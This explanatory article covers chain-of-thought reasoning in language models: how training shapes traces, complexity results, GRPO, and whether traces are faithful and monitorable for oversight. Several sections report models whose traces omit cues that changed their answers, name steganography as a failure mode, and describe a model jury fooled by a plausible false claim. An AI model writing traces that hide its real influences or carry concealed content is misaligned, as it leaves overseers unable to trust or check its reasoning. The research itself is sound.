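# Chain-of-thought reasoning in AI models: how it is trained, how far it can be predicted, and how faithful it is

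## What a reasoning model writes before it answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this practice chain of thought (CoT), and the text a model writes between the question and the answer in one run is its reasoning trace. While reasoning, a model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models. The practice dates from 2022, when people found that ordinary language models did better on multi-step problems when prompted to write down the steps. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to do this without prompting, and the leading systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now work this way.

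Developers train models to write traces in order to get better answers, but people who want to oversee AI systems are also interested in the traces. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended reading them "for the intent to misbehave", and warned that this method misses some misbehaviour and may prove fragile. How well it works depends on whether the text shows what produced the model's behaviour. It also depends on what future traces will contain, which is hard to predict because most of the training scores only the answer and not the text before it.

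### Tokens, traces and answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's neural network uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all of the probability may fall on "34" after "17 × 2 =", while it spreads over hundreds of candidates after "The school". A program then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can lead to different texts on different runs.

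A reasoning model's output has two parts. Write x for the question, z for the trace and a for the answer. The model samples z first, and then samples a from probabilities that depend on both x and z:

p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, start from this split and obtain the overall chance of an answer by adding up over every trace that could have come before it:

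p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(a | x, z)

Suppose a model writes careful working on 20% of its runs and is then right 90% of the time, and writes hasty working on the other 80% and is then right 30% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Careful working appears in 0.18 / 0.42, or about 43%, of the correct runs, which is more than twice its share of all runs. Nobody can compute the full sum for a real model, because there are too many possible traces to add up. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models gives the length of a trace as anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

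Here is an invented trace for a simple question: if a school buys 17 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 58, how many pens are left?

> 17 boxes of 12. 17 × 10 = 170 and 17 × 2 = 34, so 204 pens. 204 − 58 = 156. Check: 156 + 58 = 214, which is 10 too many. So 146.

The answer that follows is "146 pens remain". Each token of the trace becomes part of the input for every later token. By the time the network has to produce "204", the text already contains 170 and 34, so it only has to add them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot run for longer on a harder question. Writing avoids this limit because the model can record a partial result, build on it in the next pass and continue for as many steps as the problem requires.

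The trace doesn't show the network's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes during each pass and uses to produce token probabilities. The example doesn't explain how the network got from "17 × 2" to "34", or why it split 12 into 10 and 2. The model also keeps no private record of its reasoning to compare with the text. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe points out that a researcher can stop a run, alter the trace and restart the model from the altered version, and the model cannot distinguish the result from its own work. The written steps can therefore help the model reach its answer without showing the computation that produced each step.

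### How training shapes the trace

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer gradually adjusts the network's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in a vast body of text. That text includes textbooks, worked solutions, forum arguments and commented code, so the resulting base model can already continue a mathematics problem with plausible working, written the way people write it. Pretraining teaches the network to predict what people write when they work through a problem, but does not require it to reach those predictions by the same steps.

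In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score is often an outcome reward, which depends only on the result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes two well-known cases from Chinese developers. The rules for DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded a correct answer and the required format without directly considering the content of the trace, and Kimi K1.5's training rewarded traces largely for leading to a correct answer. Such training still changes the trace, because the trace's tokens are part of the attempt being reinforced. In the made-up example with careful and hasty working, a reward for correct answers would make careful working more common, since it is over-represented among the correct runs. Any other habit that correlates with correct answers would also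 become more common, whether or not it makes the trace a more accurate account of the model's reasoning.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable, predictable

Discussions of reasoning traces often conflate four questions: whether a person can read the trace, whether it gives the real reasons for the answer, whether a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing, and whether anyone could have predicted the trace.

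Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the trace. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the question's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4. The paper separately grades coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. A trace in an unreadable code can get full marks for coverage if an expert who decodes it finds every step. On hard questions that the models had answered correctly, all five of the 2025 models examined scored above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. Another language model did the grading.

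Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace states the factors that really produced the answer. This is much harder to establish, since one side of the comparison is a computation that nobody can yet fully interpret; Emmons and colleagues give that as their reason for measuring something else. Indirect tests exist. Nwadike and colleagues propose changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes with it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways for a trace to fail:

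- post-hoc rationalisation, where the text supplies reasons for an answer that was settled on other grounds;
- scaffolding, where the model needs the extra tokens in order to compute but the words do not reflect the computation;
- steganography, where the choice or order of words carries a hidden content.

They add that no single test catches all three. Faithful reasoning can also be incorrect. The line "204 − 58 = 156" might be a faithful record of a mistake.

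Monitorability is how well a reader can identify a given property of the model's behaviour from the trace, such as whether the model is cheating on a programming task. It depends on both the reader and the property. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) counts a behaviour as monitorable for a class of monitors only if a monitor in that class detects it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common label.

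The four answers can easily differ. Suppose the question about the pens had come with a note giving 146 as the answer, and the model answered 146 because of the note but still wrote out a clear multiplication and subtraction. The trace would be legible but unfaithful. It would be monitorable for arithmetic errors but not for the note's influence. Anyone who had seen a few such traces could also have predicted this one almost word for word. Researchers deliberately plant such cues in experiments called hint tests, and Amii's explainer describes one in which models did not reliably mention the hints that had changed their answers.

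Monitoring can also fail when there is some evidence of a link between trace and answer. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight model, look for security flaws in code. They found a pattern in its activations associated with the step where the trace identifies a vulnerability. Suppressing this pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses using the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jury's grades were exactly right 42% of the time; calling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program write past the end of its memory. The jury unanimously accepted this claim, although the functions in question all stop at the same null character,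 so no such overflow can occur. A human expert with the same materials rejected it.

The causal finding is modest because the difference from random patterns is of borderline statistical significance. An effect on the verdict also falls well short of showing that the whole trace is faithful. The monitoring finding is harder to dismiss, since the jury had all the information it needed but lacked the ability to judge a plausible technical argument.

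### Two kinds of prediction

Asking whether a trace could have been predicted can mean two things. The forecast may concern a training method, such as whether models trained under a given reward will write longer traces, drift out of readable English, or leave out the cues that influenced their answers. This kind of forecast is about the whole distribution p(z | x) and how training shifts it, and testing later models can prove it wrong. The forecast may also concern where the trace of a single run will go, given the question and perhaps the first few lines.

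Someone could be good at forecasting a model's general tendency and still have no idea what the next run will contain. Predicting the exact wording is hopeless. If every token in a 1,000-token trace had a probability of 0.9, the probability of that exact trace would be 0.9 to the power 1,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A model defines a distribution over many possible traces, and any one trace is a single draw from it. For this reason, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, object to studying one trace at a time. They propose resampling, which means cutting a trace at a chosen point and having the model write the rest again many times.

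Resampling estimates how likely each final answer is from a given point in a trace. If we cut the trace about the pens just after "204 − 58 = 156" and sample 100 continuations, perhaps 70 will correct the mistake and end at 146, and 30 will end at 156. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) repeats this procedure at successive points along a trace to track how these probabilities change. Across several open-weight models (models whose weights the developer has published), traces that reached the same final answer with similar levels of uncertainty along the way took quite different routes to it. Someone could therefore predict a run's final answer correctly and still be wrong about nearly everything that leads up to it.

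### Raw traces and summaries

All of this requires access to the trace, which users of the leading commercial models mostly do not have. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw text. On its newest models, customers must request even the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the same arrangement for the Gemini models. All three companies still charge for the full trace, and OpenAI and Google report how many tokens it took.

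*Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud service AWS, records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. An older OpenAI guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, cites safety as a reason to withhold raw traces, which sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Another reason is that competitors could use raw traces to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Open-weight models are the main exception. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can expose the raw traces of the company's gpt-oss models, a feature that its hosted models lack.

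A summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace in research. A summary of the pens problem might read "multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then subtract, which gives 146", leaving out the slip to 156 and the check that caught it. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can strip out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A readable summary therefore tells researchers little about how legible the original was. If a planted hint is missing from the summary, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. An outsider with only the summary also cannot resample from the middle of the raw trace.

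These limits affect which models researchers study. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two of the company's own models and three open-weight ones because those were the models whose internal traces they could get. Davies and Bearman point out that a third party cannot reproduce a developer's published scores for faithfulness or monitorability without the traces behind them. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access. This has a precedent in a pilot risk assessment in early 2026, in which participating developers shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. Researchers without such an agreement can study open-weight models, whose traces may differ from those of the strongest systems, or accept the developers' figures without checking them.

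## 2022 to 2024: reasoning on request, and the first tests of whether it explains the answer

In 2021, large language models could often write a correct short program but then fail to predict its output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to requiring the model to answer in a single pass through the network. They proposed letting the model write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before it answers.

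The researchers first tested the scratchpad on addition. They trained some models on sums of up to eight digits with only the question and the total, and others with every column and carry of the school method written out as well. On sums of nine and ten digits, which neither group had practised, the models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one did steadily better the larger they were. Because the scratchpad models had also received more information in training, the researchers retrained some of them to answer directly. These did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad, which suggests that the benefit came largely from writing out the steps while answering.

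Chain-of-thought prompting achieved something similar without any training. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed eight worked examples in the prompt, each with a few sentences of reasoning before its answer, and the model imitated the format on a new question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The best earlier result, from a model trained for the task, was 55%. Small models did not improve. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and the researchers found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. There was also little or no improvement on problems that needed only one step. Later in 2022, other researchers found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could produce the same behaviour without worked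 examples.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the text helped, using another Google model, LaMDA. It solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. The improvement disappeared when LaMDA wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning before the answer (6.4%), and when it gave the reasoning after the answer (6.1%).

The text seemed to explain the answer because it looked like a student's working and the answer followed from it. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's traces that had ended in correct answers and found sound reasoning in all but one or two. When an answer was wrong, a reader could often point to the faulty line. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but added a caveat that many readers forgot, that a full account of the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

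### Why writing the steps helps

Language models of this kind are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, and each position can draw on information from earlier ones. A transformer can therefore do many operations in parallel, but the number it can do one after another is limited by the number of layers. Writing a token gets around this limit, because a result from the last layer becomes part of the text and goes through all the layers again on the next pass.

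Shuffling five cards shows where this matters. If the cards start in the order 12345, swapping the first two gives 21345, moving the last card to the front gives 52134, and swapping the first two again gives 25134. The order of the moves matters, because doing both swaps first and then moving the last card gives 51234. Someone who writes down the new order after each move can work through a list of 1,000 moves in 1,000 easy steps. Without writing anything down, a person with many helpers can combine the moves in pairs, then combine the 500 results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds. A list of a million moves takes about 20 rounds. Since the number of rounds grows with the length of the list, though slowly, a network with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few.

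Adding up a long list of numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7 is easier. The order of the numbers makes no difference, so a network can tally them all at once. Complexity theorists separate the two kinds of problem by comparing them with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. This comparison is also the standard way to study transformers, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Two classes of problem are important here:

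- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, provided that the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method.

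Under common formal assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. The card problem, which is to compose permutations of five objects, is among the hardest in the class NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for it would give a fixed-depth method for every problem in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no such transformer can solve the card problem for lists of every length. Most complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody had proved it when the main papers on chain of thought appeared, and those papers' results on the card problem depend on it.

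Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much power each additional amount of writing brings. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written tokens. The left term is the set that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and the right term is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer gains very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem where it would help. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can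 simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input once and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking the order of five cards is such a task, with the 120 possible orders as the states. With polynomially many tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The left-hand side of the formula requires a slightly idealised transformer, with small changes to its attention and its normalisation of activations.

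Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar result with a construction that is easier to picture. For any circuit with T gates, the transformer writes one token per gate, in order. To write each token, it looks up the values of the gate's inputs, which are already in the text, and computes the gate's output. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore imitate a circuit of any depth, as long as it writes T tokens.

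They also trained small transformers on the card problem. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Models that wrote the intermediate orders solved the problem. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate orders during training but could not write them down and read them back, and it did not solve the problem well. This group was included because the models that wrote steps might otherwise have done better only because they received more instruction.

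The theorems show what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, but they do not guarantee that training will find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network may handle a short list of shuffles without writing anything. They matter for faithfulness because they give the best reason to expect traces to be informative on some problems. If a task needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, and the model solves it reliably, then some intermediate results must have passed through the text. Those results may not be in a form that a person would understand, and the argument does not apply to tasks that the network could have solved in one pass.

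### Changing the question and changing the trace

The question x influences the trace z, and x and z together influence the answer a. The trace can fail as an explanation at either stage. The first two well-known tests of faithfulness, both from 2023, intervened at different stages.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues that favoured a particular answer and then read the traces. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe one version in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, in which the worked examples in the prompt carried the bias. The model's answer followed the bias, but its trace gave a different explanation and did not mention the biased examples. Suppose every worked example in a prompt has the answer (A). If a model answers (C) to a new question with ordinary examples but (A) with these, the pattern has influenced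 it. If the trace then justifies (A) purely on the merits, it leaves out something that affected the answer.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration, for modern language models, that features of a prompt can influence answers without appearing in the explanation. The method is persuasive because it doesn't require interpreting the network's activations. Comparing answers with and without the cue shows whether the cue had an effect, and anyone can check whether the trace mentions it. The result proves that a plausible trace can omit a real influence, but because the researchers built the prompts to mislead, it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary questions. From 2025, researchers adapted the design into hint tests for reasoning models.

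Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company Anthropic, kept the question the same and changed the trace. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, sampling 100 traces per question, with an average length of four sentences. In the first test, they cut a trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer however much they removed, the reasoning had probably been post-hoc.

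In the second test, another model inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model had to find the share of the population that owns at least four. In its original trace, the model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the other model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so in this case its answer depended on the written steps.

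The results varied widely between tasks. The last two columns of the table show roughly how often cutting the reasoning and inserting a mistake each changed the answer.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
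| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra questions, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer with no trace more than 60% of the time. On the three sets of science questions, it differed less than 10% of the time. How much the model relied on the trace was a poor predictor of how much the trace helped. The model relied heavily on its reasoning on LogiQA and gained one percentage point, while on HellaSwag it relied on its reasoning somewhat and did worse than without it.

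Two further tests checked whether the trace helped for some reason other than its meaning. In one, the researchers replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computation, and accuracy did not rise on any task. In the other, a model that was not given the question paraphrased the traces, in case the exact wording carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed almost the same, so at least in the model tested, the benefit seemed to come from the ordinary meaning of the sentences.

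Lanham and colleagues also compared how often the trace changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, it did so more often in a 13-billion-parameter model than in the 175-billion-parameter one. On sums whose difficulty the researchers could control, models relied less on the trace when they were larger or when the sums were easier. This is probably because a more capable model can already answer without the steps. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might choose a less capable model for the task.

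That advice treats reliance on the written reasoning as a stand-in for faithfulness, but either can occur without the other. A model that can do a sum in one pass may still write an accurate account of how it does it, and Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. A high reliance score also does not rule out the failure that Turpin and colleagues found. A cue in the question could lead the model to write slanted reasoning, and the answer could then depend entirely on that reasoning. Cutting or corrupting it would change the answer, so it would pass both tests without mentioning the cue. Lanham and colleagues presented each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and noted that they could not independently observe the model's real reasoning to compare it with what the model wrote.

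### Dots in place of words

The experiments with dots may have been flawed, because the models might have been unable to use meaningless tokens, or the questions might have been of a kind where such tokens could not help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task where these tokens should help and trained a small transformer to do it.

In the task, called 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must say whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 05, 75, 22, 13 the answer is yes, because the last three strings give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first position and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second. With 12 strings there are 220 possible triples, which is a lot to check in a four-layer network. But there are only 66 pairs, and the model can compute all their sums at the same time if it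 has somewhere to store the results, which the dots provide. At each dot's position, one layer can add a pair, and the next can check whether a third string completes it. The final position then only has to check whether any of the dots found a match.

On lists of 12 strings, models that wrote dots before answering scored 100%. Models that answered immediately scored 66%, close to chance, even though they had made five times as many passes through the training data. The researchers then froze most of a trained network and varied the number of dots. Accuracy rose with more dots, which indicates that the activations at those positions held useful results that a reader could not see in the text.

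The models were hard to train. They learned to use dots only when half of their training examples spelled out the pair sums, in a form where no sum depended on an earlier one. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on slightly longer lists, no better than answering immediately. Training on worked solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results, as steps in human reasoning usually do, also did not teach the models to use dots.

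Dots also cannot do everything that words can. Every dot is the same, so writing one passes no result back to the bottom of the stack. Dots allow more parallel computation but add no sequential steps, and Pfau and colleagues note that a transformer with polynomially many dots is still confined to TC⁰. Under the usual assumption, even that many dots would not let it follow an arbitrarily long list of card shuffles. The experiment showed that a transformer can do useful work at positions where the text reveals nothing, but not that the chatbots of the time were doing so. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had gained nothing from filler on ordinary question-and-answer and mathematics tests.

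Pfau and colleagues warned against assuming that the null result of 2023 would hold for larger models, and it did not. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports modest gains in two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, from a prompt with five examples that contained filler. On a task that involved adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On two-step questions about the position of a letter, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61% to 70%. Filler made no difference when it came before the question instead of between the question and the answer.

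### Training on successful traces

Prompting didn't change a model's weights, but STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, was the first widely used method to train a model on its own successful reasoning. As *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises it, the model writes traces for a set of questions with known answers, the program keeps the traces that end in the correct answer, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The cycle then repeats. Nobody has to write out the reasoning by hand, a requirement that had limited earlier attempts to train on worked solutions.

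Filtering by the answer can quickly change the kind of reasoning a model writes. In the earlier example of careful and hasty working, a careful trace is three times more likely than a hasty one to end in the correct answer and pass the filter. If fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the surviving mixture exactly, the odds of careful working triple with each cycle, from 1:4 to 3:4, 9:4 and 27:4. Its share of runs rises from 20% to 43%, 69% and 87%, and overall accuracy rises from 42% to 82%.

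The filter checks only the final answer, so it also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. This may not matter much on GSM8K, where it is hard to get the right number by accident. Wei and colleagues noted that faulty reasoning was much more likely to reach the correct answer on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, worthless reasoning will pass the filter about half the time, and training will then reinforce it along with the good reasoning.

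Nye and colleagues had already proposed a more direct approach in 2021, using reinforcement learning to teach models to use a scratchpad without worked examples. The model would receive a reward for each correct answer, and the reward would shrink as the model wrote more tokens.

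## Late 2024: reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt at each, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the improvement to large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Accuracy rose smoothly as OpenAI trained the model for longer and as it let the model write for longer before answering.

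The announcement explained little about how the training worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that outside observers suspected it used human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI did commit to not training "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the hidden traces, because it wanted to be able to monitor them, for instance for signs of manipulating the user. In *An Alien Mind*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), later set out the argument that training which optimises only the outcome gives the model no direct incentive to hide objectionable aims in the trace. The commitment had limits from the start, since the o1 announcement also describes teaching the model the company's safety rules and how to reason about them.

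### DeepSeek's public recipe

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, together with its weights and a technical report that later appeared in *Nature*. The report, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes two models. The researchers made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They showed it no worked examples first, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. R1, the model that DeepSeek intended for users, went through several more training stages.

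Guo and colleagues used a short template to instruct R1-Zero to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They scored each attempt with simple rules. The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer matched the known one or, for code, whether the program passed its tests. The format reward, weighted equally, depended on whether the reasoning was between its markers. They avoided using a neural network to grade these tasks because models in long training runs tend to find and exploit a grader's flaws.

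This approach needs questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, which are hard to mark automatically. It also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess earns the full accuracy reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts brought it to 86.7%. The model's responses grew steadily longer, although neither reward was based on length. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

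### How GRPO assigns credit

DeepSeek trained both models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such method needs a baseline, because a correct answer means little on a question the model always gets right. The older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate the final score from each point in the text. Guo and colleagues point out that the score is especially hard to estimate with long traces, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO instead compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same question.

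One round works as follows:

1. The current model, written π_old, makes G attempts at a question x, each consisting of a trace z_i and an answer a_i. R1-Zero made 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r_i.
3. The program turns each reward into an advantage A_i, which measures how well the attempt did compared with the group.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights θ so that attempts with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

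The advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Training then increases the objective

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i min( ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) ] − β KL(π_θ || π_ref)

ρ_i = π_θ(z_i, a_i | x) / π_old(z_i, a_i | x)

The ratio ρ_i measures how much more probable an attempt has become since the model wrote it. Clipping limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, raising a good attempt's probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which raises that limit to eleven times the original probability. The last term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance between the two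 models, and β sets the size of the penalty.

If the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule. If a fraction p of the attempts are correct, a correct one has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has an advantage of −√(p/(1 − p)). A correct attempt therefore receives more credit when fewer attempts are correct. Its advantage is +2.65 if one attempt in eight is correct and +0.38 if seven are. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, the rewards are identical and the question provides no training signal in that round.

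The advantage is calculated for the whole attempt, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same +1.73. The trace about the pens, for example, contained the slip "204 − 58 = 156" and then a check that caught it. If that trace were one of the two correct attempts, training would reinforce the slip as much as the check, along with any steps that did nothing. *DeepSeekMath* also tests an alternative that scores each step separately, but it needs another model to judge the steps. R1-Zero's training used only the score for the whole attempt.

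Over many attempts, some of this misplaced credit cancels out. Suppose a pointless phrase appears in half of the correct attempts and half of the wrong ones. In the group of eight, that is one correct attempt and three wrong ones, so the total push on the phrase is 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or zero apart from rounding. But if the phrase happens to appear in both correct attempts and three of the wrong ones, the push is +1.73. Useless habits can therefore spread or die out by chance.

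### What the objective predicts

Clipping and normalisation affect how training proceeds. The underlying goal is simpler. For one question x, it is to maximise

E[R(a)] − β KL(π || π_ref)

where R(a) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the trained model's own attempts. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward:

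π*(z, a | x) = π_ref(z, a | x) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition shows that

E[R(a)] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best model is π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as a form of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Mroueh derives a similar formula for GRPO without clipping. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the factor, but the factor is still the same for all right answers and the same for all wrong ones, with a different value for each group.

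To see what this means for the traces, consider only the attempts that end in a particular answer a:

π*(z | x, a) = π_ref(z, a | x) exp(R(a)/β) / Σ_z′ π_ref(z′, a | x) exp(R(a)/β) = π_ref(z | x, a)

The reward factor is the same for every trace that leads to a given answer, so it cancels out of those traces' relative probabilities. Training changes how often the model reaches each answer, but the traces that lead to the same answer keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model.

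Suppose the reference model writes either plain traces that are easy to follow or terse ones, and that exp(1/β) = 9.

| Attempt | Reference share | Factor | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 0.30 | 9 | 2.70 | 64.3% |
| Plain and wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.1% |
| Terse and right | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 21.4% |
| Terse and wrong | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 7.1% |

The products add up to 4.20, and dividing each by this total gives the new shares. Accuracy rises from 40% to 86%. Plain traces rise from 60% to about 71% of all attempts because they were more often right to begin with. But they make up 75% of the right answers both before and after training.

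As β shrinks towards zero, wrong answers disappear and the result approaches what Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model. This is the distribution produced by sampling from the base model and discarding every wrong attempt. In the example, plain traces would level off at 75% of all attempts, however long training went on. On a question that the base model gets right 15.6% of the time, no kind of trace can become more than 1/0.156, or about 6.4, times as common as it was.

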